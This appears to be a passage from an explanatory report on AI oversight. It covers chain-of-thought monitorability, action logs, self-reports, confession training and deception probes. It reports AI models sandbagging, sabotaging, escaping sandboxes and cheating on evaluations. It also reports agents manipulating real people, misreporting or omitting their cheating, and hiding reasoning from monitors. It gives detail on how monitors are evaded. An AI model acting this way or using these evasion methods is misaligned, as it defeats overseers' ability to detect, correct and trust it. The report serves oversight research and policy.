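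The study also found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Since developers were using it more and more, this suggested that the problem might stay small. OpenAI concluded that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this could change. Less reassuringly, larger open models had more control than smaller ones, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by up to four percentage points.

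In May, Taylor, lead author of UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, gave a similar personal assessment. Taylor said that when an AI system deliberately did something bad, people could usually catch it by reading its reasoning or getting it to admit what it had done, but that this might become harder later.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The optimism about controllability lasted six months, until OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, managed 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking managed 1.7%. GPT-5.4's 0.3% isn't directly comparable with these figures because it came from texts of roughly 2,500 tokens, and longer texts are harder to control.

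Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, although the March study's results suggested it would fall. OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It was fairly confident that training had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the rise.

UK AISI tested Astra before its release and reported its results in the same document. On AISI's controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. These figures are much higher than OpenAI's, especially for Sol, so a regulator could not set a limit on controllability without also specifying the test. In both sets of results, though, controllability is much higher for Astra than for Sol, and it falls as the reasoning gets longer.

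UK AISI measured how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. It used competition maths problems, rated by how long they take people, and found the length at which a model solves half of them without writing anything first. That length was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Sol would usually have needed to write out some of its reasoning to solve a 15-minute problem, but Astra could often answer one straight away.

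The exact increase is uncertain. UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training and so could have remembered answers instead of working them out. The critical analysis of OpenAI's statements described earlier put the gap between the models at about four times rather than almost nine. OpenAI's own tests also show an increase, including on tasks where the model has to give a number immediately and so can't move its reasoning into its answer.

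The proxies don't show whether monitors actually miss more, so OpenAI also ran the tests developed by Guan and colleagues, without encouraging Astra to hide anything. It used Sol as the monitor and varied what the monitor could see:

- With the reasoning alone, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.
- With the actions alone, it scored higher on Astra.
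- With both, it scored lower on Astra at most lengths, so the clearer actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

Monitors that saw the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out or play down the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared texts of the same length, much of the difference disappeared.

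In two tests, monitoring failures persisted even when the reasoning was long. One tests whether a patient's opinion sways a model's answer to a health question. The opinion did change Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, so the monitor could not detect the influence. The other test, which involves destructive actions, had the same problem. Asking a model to reason at greater length would not fix failures of this type.

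UK AISI found that Astra's compressed reasoning was mostly understandable but contained more phrases of unclear meaning than earlier models' reasoning. Reasoning can also fail to reach the people who need it. Outside users see only summaries, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. UK AISI had planned to rely on such summaries in its own cyber evaluations. A developer with a readable chain of thought could therefore still fail a rule that requires the information to reach an outside overseer.

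### When the model tries to hide

OpenAI then gave Astra forbidden tasks and in most cases told it to keep them secret. The monitors did not see these instructions. The table shows how the results depended on what the monitor could read.

| Forbidden task | Monitor reads only the reasoning | Monitor reads reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, with no mention of a monitor | 100% recall | 100% recall |
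| Attack the same target after being told that a monitor reads the reasoning | Substantially lower recall | 100% recall |
| Secretly sabotage a replica of OpenAI's services | Astra escapes detection much more often than Sol | A specialised monitor misses almost nothing |
| Secretly break out of a sandbox | Astra sometimes escapes detection, mainly when it reasons briefly | No successful evasion |
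| Secretly do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge | Recall below 11% | Recall close to zero |
| Secretly do badly on coding tasks | Zero recall | 2.1% recall |

The planted-target results are the clearest evidence of how a model behaves when it knows about its monitor. OpenAI had to order the attack because Astra rarely attempted it otherwise. In the second condition, Astra wrote much less reasoning even though nobody asked it to hide anything, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. In the test of dangerous knowledge, however, mentioning the monitor had little effect on recall, which collapsed only when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection.

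In the sabotage test, OpenAI started from real employees' coding sessions and rebuilt the relevant services in isolation. Astra had to do an ordinary programming job while carrying out a hidden task, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A specialised monitor with access to everything caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's working monitoring system also had to rank each problem by urgency, and Astra sometimes kept its attempts below the top priority, the level at which the system pages the security team. Under a function-based rule that required a responder to know within 15 minutes, such a case would be a failure even though the system had detected something.

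Monitoring performs worst on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. On the test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked. A specialised monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even after OpenAI told Sol to hide them, but less than 11% of Astra's. The combined figures in the table come from a general monitor, the first layer of OpenAI's working system, which caught almost none of either model's errors on this test, even when the models did not try to hide them. The general monitor therefore missed information that was present in Sol's reasoning, but much of that information was absent from Astra's. Reading the actions as well helps little, because the only action is a wrong answer. This gap is serious because regulators and developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

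OpenAI also asked the models to make themselves easier or harder to monitor. Astra could lower its measured monitorability but could not raise it above its normal level. A model like this could still behave normally in the test and write less revealing text afterwards.

### Reasoning that a task requires

OpenAI gave Astra hard maths problems to solve secretly while it did ordinary programming. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it had to reason in writing. Astra solved them, but a monitor that looked for irrelevant maths in its reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought.

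This supports the argument behind Schulz's safety case, that a model can't do a dangerous task unseen if it has to write out the reasoning. But the experiment made detection easier because the monitor was told what kind of side task to look for. Maths also looks out of place in a programming job, whereas the technical reasoning behind a harmful action may look like ordinary work. A model might have to write down a calculation but not its purpose. As models improve, they can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. If UK AISI's estimate is roughly right, many problems that take people between four and 30 minutes no longer reliably require a model to do so.

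### GPT-6.2 Astra and the trend since September

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. The reasoning signal has therefore continued to decline for at least one more release, but monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape in those tests.

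GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its scores harder to trust. Thezvi argues that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. This claim goes further than the published tests, in which the chain of thought still helps detect ordinary misbehaviour, but monitoring already has little value for detecting sandbagging.

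UK AISI's tests of frontier models before release also show the trend found in OpenAI's own tests. Based on UK AISI's results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected in May. A companion article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), adds that oversight is increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. These results carry particular weight because UK AISI doesn't sell models. On Astra, however, it tested only whether the model had abilities that could help it evade monitors, not whether it evaded them. It could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

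### Why models are getting harder to monitor

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several parts of training affect the two proxies. It found that unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to architecture. A base model has been through initial training on large amounts of text, but not yet reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

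Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A plausible reason for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning is that human writers skip steps. If a page contains "17 × 24 = 408", a model can predict the answer well only by doing the multiplication before it writes the first digit. Training that improves such predictions also teaches the model to do more work between words.

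The finding is awkward for supporters of design rules because, although a regulator could limit recurrent depth or other changes to architecture, limiting how well base models predict text would come close to limiting progress itself. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. Such figures could help a regulator estimate a planned model's unwritten reasoning before the developer finishes training it.

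The Astra system card's statement about architecture and the November study's finding can both be true. The system card denied that architecture was responsible for controllability, whereas the study links architecture to unwritten reasoning. The findings on reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability in the March results but could increase it in Astra and in the November study. Researchers evidently don't understand this relationship well enough to predict the next model's controllability from its training plan.

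OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were not better at evading monitors in some of the November study's tests. A rule that treated high controllability as proof of failure would therefore sometimes be wrong, so the proxies are better used to trigger direct tests of recall.

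Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they have lost. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computing in total, so a company handling millions of requests has a strong reason not to do it. Guan and colleagues also found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, improved detection on many tests. This takes less computing than running every task at greater length, but it depends on the model reasoning openly when questioned.

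Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to restore the monitorability of written reasoning by adding a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its final output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one because training had compressed it, one because training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor, and one because of the documents in its training data. Monitorability improved in all three.

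The method rewards informative text without penalising admissions of misbehaviour, so it avoids the direct incentive to conceal that ruined the signal in OpenAI's experiment of March 2025. But it still trains on the chain of thought, so a simple ban on such training would rule it out. Text can also predict an answer very well without revealing why the model gave it. It is unknown whether the method would restore monitorability in a frontier model that has information about its monitor.

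### Is the signal still working or nearly lost?

On an optimistic reading, developers never needed to rely on the chain of thought alone. OpenAI's working system also reads actions, and monitors with access to both still catch almost all the staged sabotage. When the model isn't trying to hide, its reasoning adds a lot to what its actions reveal. The reasoning is also useful for investigating incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as writing that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

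Supporters of this reading can add that almost all the alarming results come from models following instructions, and that a model that can hide its reasoning may not be inclined to. OpenAI reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and it considers the model's good behaviour its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. But Astra wrote less, without being asked to, after it learned about the monitor, so the distinction between ability and tendency is less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

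The pessimistic reading starts from the rise in controllability at a fixed length, from 1.7% to 60.9% over two model generations. The combined monitor also did worse on Astra in ordinary conditions. OpenAI writes that if later models show similar declines, it will probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems. At Astra's launch, Pachocki told reporters that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

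The success of combined monitoring is also weaker evidence for written reasoning than it seems. In the planted-target test, recall from the reasoning fell sharply after Astra learned about the monitor, but the combined monitor still caught every attack because the actions were so incriminating that it hardly needed the text. The combined monitor failed in the sandbagging tests, where actions reveal little and the text matters most. So the optimistic reading is right about blatant sabotage for now, mainly because of the actions, but written reasoning is already too weak a signal to rely on for detecting covert sandbagging.

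The most useful figure would be how much a monitor's recall improves when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions, at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of cases from actions alone and 95% with the reasoning, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the figures for the next model are 94% and 95%, the combined recall is unchanged, but the reasoning now adds only one point. Readers would not see this drop if the developer published only the combined figure.

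To settle the question, outside evaluators would need to measure this difference on misbehaviour whose actions look innocent, such as deliberately mediocre safety research. The agents would have to know about the monitor and have an incentive to avoid it, without being told to do so. The evaluators would also have to use the same monitor and tasks for every model. If the reasoning still added much recall over the next two or three model generations, an information requirement could reasonably be based partly on it. If the difference shrank towards zero, the signal would be lost where it is most needed, even if monitors still caught every obvious act of sabotage.

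## What actions, records and self-reports can show

A model can't delete a database, move money or copy its own weights without acting through software outside itself, such as the program that runs its tool calls, the operating system and the network. All of these can record the action, even if the model left its plan out of its written reasoning. The records don't depend on the model's cooperation, and they would still be available if every developer switched to models that reason without text.

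### What a developer can record

| Record | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which commands did the agent issue? | What a program did after the agent started it |
| File changes | What did the agent alter or delete? | Whether new code does what the agent claims |
| Network connections | Which outside systems did it contact, and how much data left? | What encrypted traffic contained |
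| Logins | Whose credentials did it use, and on what system? | Whether it knew that it lacked permission |
| New processes | Which programs or further agents did it start? | What they were for |
| Computing use | Is anything running that nobody scheduled? | What the computation is |

These records are most useful together. The tool call may show only that an agent ran a script with an ordinary name, while the network log shows that the script contacted a server outside the company and the login record shows that it used an engineer's password. Reviewers can then see a problem without interpreting the agent's reasoning, but only if someone decided beforehand what the agent was allowed to do, since some agents contact outside servers as part of their routine work.

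UK AISI faced this difficulty in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a record that one had gone online was little evidence of misconduct. Its security monitoring raised an alert because a test system was connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that staff ended the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert. The tests had begun three days before it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that investigators eventually found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that AISI had not built its monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous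 capabilities* (2026) describes how it added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing.

Other organisations were slower. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that all the incidents disclosed by early August took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months. More logging would have shortened these delays only if a person or program had also read the logs as they arrived.

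Developers can search stored records for past incidents. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search misses few such incidents, because a search that catches only 80% of them would still find all four about 41% of the time.

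### What an action leaves unexplained

Records show what an agent did much better than they show why. UK AISI had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, but still could not be certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model responsible for most of the actions in simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

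The remedy depends on why the agent caused harm. Clearer instructions might help an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones, but not one that would attack regardless of what it believed. But the action alone may be enough to show that something went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

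Some misconduct is visible only in a sequence of actions. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines the records of agents doing machine-learning research. Two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 of the 36 instances of cheating, and in 22 of these the agent wrote training data based on the test. It ran the test, checked which questions it had failed, wrote examples that covered them and ran the test again. Each step is ordinary research, but together they make the final score worthless as a measure of performance on new questions. In three of the four instances involving GPT models, the agent repeated one training recipe with different random starting values and kept the best result. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the researcher reports every result, so a monitor would also have to compare the runs with what the agent reported.

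Even the full sequence of a model's actions may not show that it underperformed deliberately. When Astra did badly on purpose in OpenAI's test of dangerous knowledge, its only action was to give a wrong answer.

In *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AISI report of May 2026, Taylor and colleagues therefore call action-only monitoring a floor. It gives baseline oversight for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but isn't sufficient on its own. The 25 experts they interviewed, from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, disagreed about how far a developer could improve on that baseline with measures such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it or making the model try the step again. If such measures are enough to prevent harm, the report explains, a developer needs less evidence before release that the model itself is well-behaved.

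The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, one of which affects records directly. Agents currently store memories and write to each other in text. If developers replaced this text with lists of numbers taken from inside the model, even a complete log of the agents' messages could be unreadable.

### How much monitors miss when they see only actions

UK AISI's December 2026 report includes a test of this floor. Researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the least protected sandbox. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The newest model tested, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached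 32%. The rate of undetected escapes therefore didn't rise steadily with each release, but it was much higher for both recent models than for the older ones.

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In 100 runs, it would therefore make about 36 attempts and escape undetected in about 16. Both rates are useful, because the 45% measures the danger once a model attempts to escape and the 16% also reflects how often it refuses. If a later version refused half as often and nothing else changed, about 31 runs in 100 would end in an undetected escape, even though the monitor would be no worse. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the public version's refusal rate could be quite different.

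The 45% counts only undetected escapes. The other 55% of attempts include both those the monitor flagged and those in which the model failed to get out, so 55% is not the monitor's recall. Part of the rise since earlier models could therefore come from greater skill at escaping. A regulator would want separate figures for how often the model escapes and how often the monitor flags an attempt, since a stronger sandbox would lower the first and better monitoring would raise the second.

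The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, probably because a longer attempt gives it more to detect. If it has a 20% chance of spotting each suspicious step, and the chances are independent, it catches a one-step escape 20% of the time and a ten-step escape 89% of the time. Stronger containment may therefore also make an agent easier to catch, because the agent has to do more before it can cause harm. Monitoring is weakest where one or two ordinary-looking commands are enough.

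All of this evidence comes from staged attempts, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Nobody knows whether it would make more attempts, fewer attempts or more careful ones if it were convinced the setting was real.

### Asking the model what it did

If records can't reveal a motive, an overseer can ask the model. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tested how well this works. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The model may hack only within a defined scope. UK AISI counts it as cheating when the model goes outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the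 system that runs the test.

UK AISI ran five models 475 times each without prompting them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. An AI monitor found the cases, about 260 in 2,375 runs, by reading both the models' reasoning and their actions. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. The institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

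When researchers later asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model named the action but said the rules allowed it, which UK AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' reasoning often did not reveal the violation either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the offending action in 87% of its cases, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

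An overseer would probably do better to ask a model for facts than to ask it to judge its own conduct. "Did you cheat?" requires the model to interpret the rules, while the answer to "Which systems did you connect to?" can be checked against the network log. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, offers some support for this. In 291 of 681 runs in which an agent took a shortcut (about 43%), its write-up identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. These write-ups admitted no wrongdoing, but a reader who knew the rules could recognise the violation from the description.

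A model can also mislead by omission, without saying anything false. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those. After such a cheat, a report that all the tests pass is literally true. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238, so in this experiment the models that disclosed the conflict most often had no cheating to admit. The absence of cheating doesn't generalize to all Claude models, since both of those in UK AISI's study cheated.

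Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studies models trained to have a hidden quirk and finds that confession rates vary greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model without such a quirk still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and the question largely determined what it confessed to.

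Models are no better at predicting their own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, then measured how often they did. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have been describing AI systems in general, with little knowledge specific to themselves. A model's assurance about how it will behave would therefore be weak evidence in a developer's safety case.

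### Training models to confess

Developers can try to make self-reports more honest through training. In OpenAI's method, the model finishes its task and then writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its answer achieved it, and notes any doubts or conflicts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

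Their argument can hold even if the grader is easy to fool. If a false denial fools the grader half the time, honesty still earns more on average as long as the grader accepts a truthful confession more than half the time. This should be easy to achieve, because a model that tampered with a test can point to the tampering, and checking one admitted fault is simpler than searching an answer for every possible fault. The argument would fail if models became so persuasive that graders accepted false denials more often than true confessions.

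OpenAI tested the idea by training a model to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In newer results, models generally admitted misbehaviour more often after confession training, but appeared to do so less often on one test. In that test, researchers tell the model that they won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay under the limit. So even a trained confession could omit the motive, which is also missing from the record of actions. Barak and colleagues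 also found that models confess less reliably when they broke a rule through confusion, and warn that a model may answer truthfully about what it is asked but never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

Confessions work even for models that write no reasoning, which is a lasting advantage over the chain of thought, but they come after the event. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they covertly misbehave. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6% across 15 environments unlike those in its training. The trained agents did better than an outside monitor of similar capability, and an agent trained on misbehaviour that researchers had ordered also reported misbehaviour it had not been told to commit. Because the report is a tool call, the system can log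 it outside the model and alert a person at once.

GPT-4.1 is far less capable than current frontier models, and the same model has to both misbehave and raise the alarm. Training can also make self-reports less honest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to deny a hidden behaviour when asked about it directly. One model did badly on maths questions in English, answered normally in other languages and denied the difference. The researchers tested lie detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, where guessing scores 0.5. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. Methods that did not read the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what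 a model believes.

Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that, with enough effort, training for honesty could become a central part of oversight as the chain of thought weakens. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

### Choosing warning signs in advance

Overseers who can't rely on a model's self-reports need to know which external events should worry them. Intelligence agencies have a method for this, called indications and warning, which doesn't require knowing what an enemy commander is thinking. Before an invasion, an army has to move fuel, ammunition and field hospitals towards the border. Analysts list such steps in peacetime, decide how to watch for each one, and agree on what combination would justify a warning.

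The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. It defines an indicator as a behaviour that could in theory signal loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, where no indicators have been observed, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work.

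Some indicators are easier to observe than others. An agent trying to run itself outside its developer's control would need credentials, computing power and a way to move very large files, and each of these leaves a record. Scheming leaves a record only if it leads to action, so a developer would have to define it by observable steps, such as an attempt to change a monitor's settings. Otherwise, the developer would again face the problem of measuring intent.

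The levels also need sharper definitions. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. The criteria for level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. In the UK AISI incident, an agent created false identities, used them to manipulate a real developer and, after someone raised the alarm, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This happened in an evaluation and caused no known harm, but it involved real people on the live internet. Two officials could reasonably assign the incident very different levels, which would lead to very different responses.

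Even so, agreeing on the signs in advance would address a failure that better sensors can't, such as OpenAI's slowness to understand unauthorised traffic that its engineers had already noticed. Under a prior rule such as suspending any agent found using an unapproved route to the internet until someone had explained the traffic, OpenAI would have had to act before it understood the agents' purpose. Such rules would also cause false alarms. Real losses of control are too rare for anyone to calibrate the list as analysts would for a common event, and an agent that knew the list could avoid the items on it.

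### What a rule could ask of these signals

A function-based rule could rely on records to establish which agent acted, on which system, when, and with whose credentials. It should measure response time from the action rather than the alert, since UK AISI's staff contained the July incident within about an hour of the alert but possibly up to three days after it began. It should also set a separate recall requirement for short, simple violations, because action-only monitors are most likely to miss these, and an average that included complicated ones would hide the misses.

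Self-reports could satisfy fewer monitoring requirements than actions or records. A rule could treat a model's admission of a violation as an alert that someone has to investigate, and require developers to check the model's factual answers against the logs. If a developer's models report 90% of staged violations, their admissions are a useful extra alarm. But the rule should not count a denial toward compliance, because it is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

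Neither signal can establish that a model did its best on a safety test or on a mediocre piece of safety research. A regulator could require developers to get that information from readable reasoning or from measurements inside the model. Where no method works, the rule could require safeguards suited to the ability the model might be hiding, which would make the information unnecessary. Those safeguards would be expensive for a developer whose model really is limited, so developers would have a reason to find a signal that distinguishes limited ability from hidden ability.

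## Is there a stable quantity to measure inside a model?

If records and self-reports can't distinguish limited ability from hidden ability, the remaining option is to look inside the model. Every answer depends on activations, which a developer can record even when the model writes no reasoning. A regulator would like to calculate a number from them that it could use as the NRC uses the water level in a fuel pool. Researchers have not found such a number for deception or hidden ability, although probes are already useful for narrower questions.

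### What makes water level a good thing to regulate

Water level has four properties that a regulator would want in any measured quantity:

- People can define it without mentioning a gauge. It is the height of the water's surface above the fuel.
- Different instruments agree on it. A radar gauge and a measuring pole work in unrelated ways and give the same answer.
- Engineers can calibrate a gauge against a known standard, by filling a tank to a marked height and checking the reading.
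- Its safe limits follow from physics. Engineers can calculate how much water it takes to cool the fuel, or to shield a person standing above it.

Together, these properties let people discover that a gauge is wrong, as workers eventually did at Fukushima's Unit 1. An engineer whose probe indicates that a model is honest needs a comparable way to check the probe.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, developers collect examples and label them, for instance as requests for help with a cyberattack or as harmless requests. They run each example through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle, as a long list of numbers for each token. They then train a small classifier to separate the two groups using only those numbers.

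The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each activation x by a weight w that it learned in training, and adds up the results with a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and a constant of zero, the score is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. The probe averages the scores of all tokens and flags the text if the average is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

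Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes were about as accurate as a language model reading the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The results helped Google deploy probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini.

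A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what its makers intended. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than dishonesty in general.

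### Can anyone define deception without the probe?

People can label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, as cybersecurity experts did for Google DeepMind. They might disagree about a borderline request, but the label doesn't depend on anything inside Gemini. A deception label, by contrast, depends on the model's internal beliefs and goals.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve an outcome. It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to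 mislead her. A detector that catches this reflex might miss a planned deception, or the reverse.

Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a story where a character would lie, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just writing the character as asked. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions. Researchers studying a language model are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

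Models that researchers have trained to lie don't solve this problem. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They had better evidence for the 13 models they built themselves. Some of these had learned to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested them with tasks such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The versions built on the newer of two base models used the gender they had learned in 78% of these tests.

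This comes close to defining a belief without a probe, because the belief affects tasks where nobody asks about it. However, Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies that another method can already expose. A regulator would most want the detector for lies that no other method exposes.

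Even with perfect labels, deceptive answers may share no feature that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may use this tactic often without having any component that represents it, because its search finds the move anew each time. If deception in language models works like this, different deceptive answers may have little in common inside the model, and there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on some of them to detect the rest.

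### Do different instruments agree?

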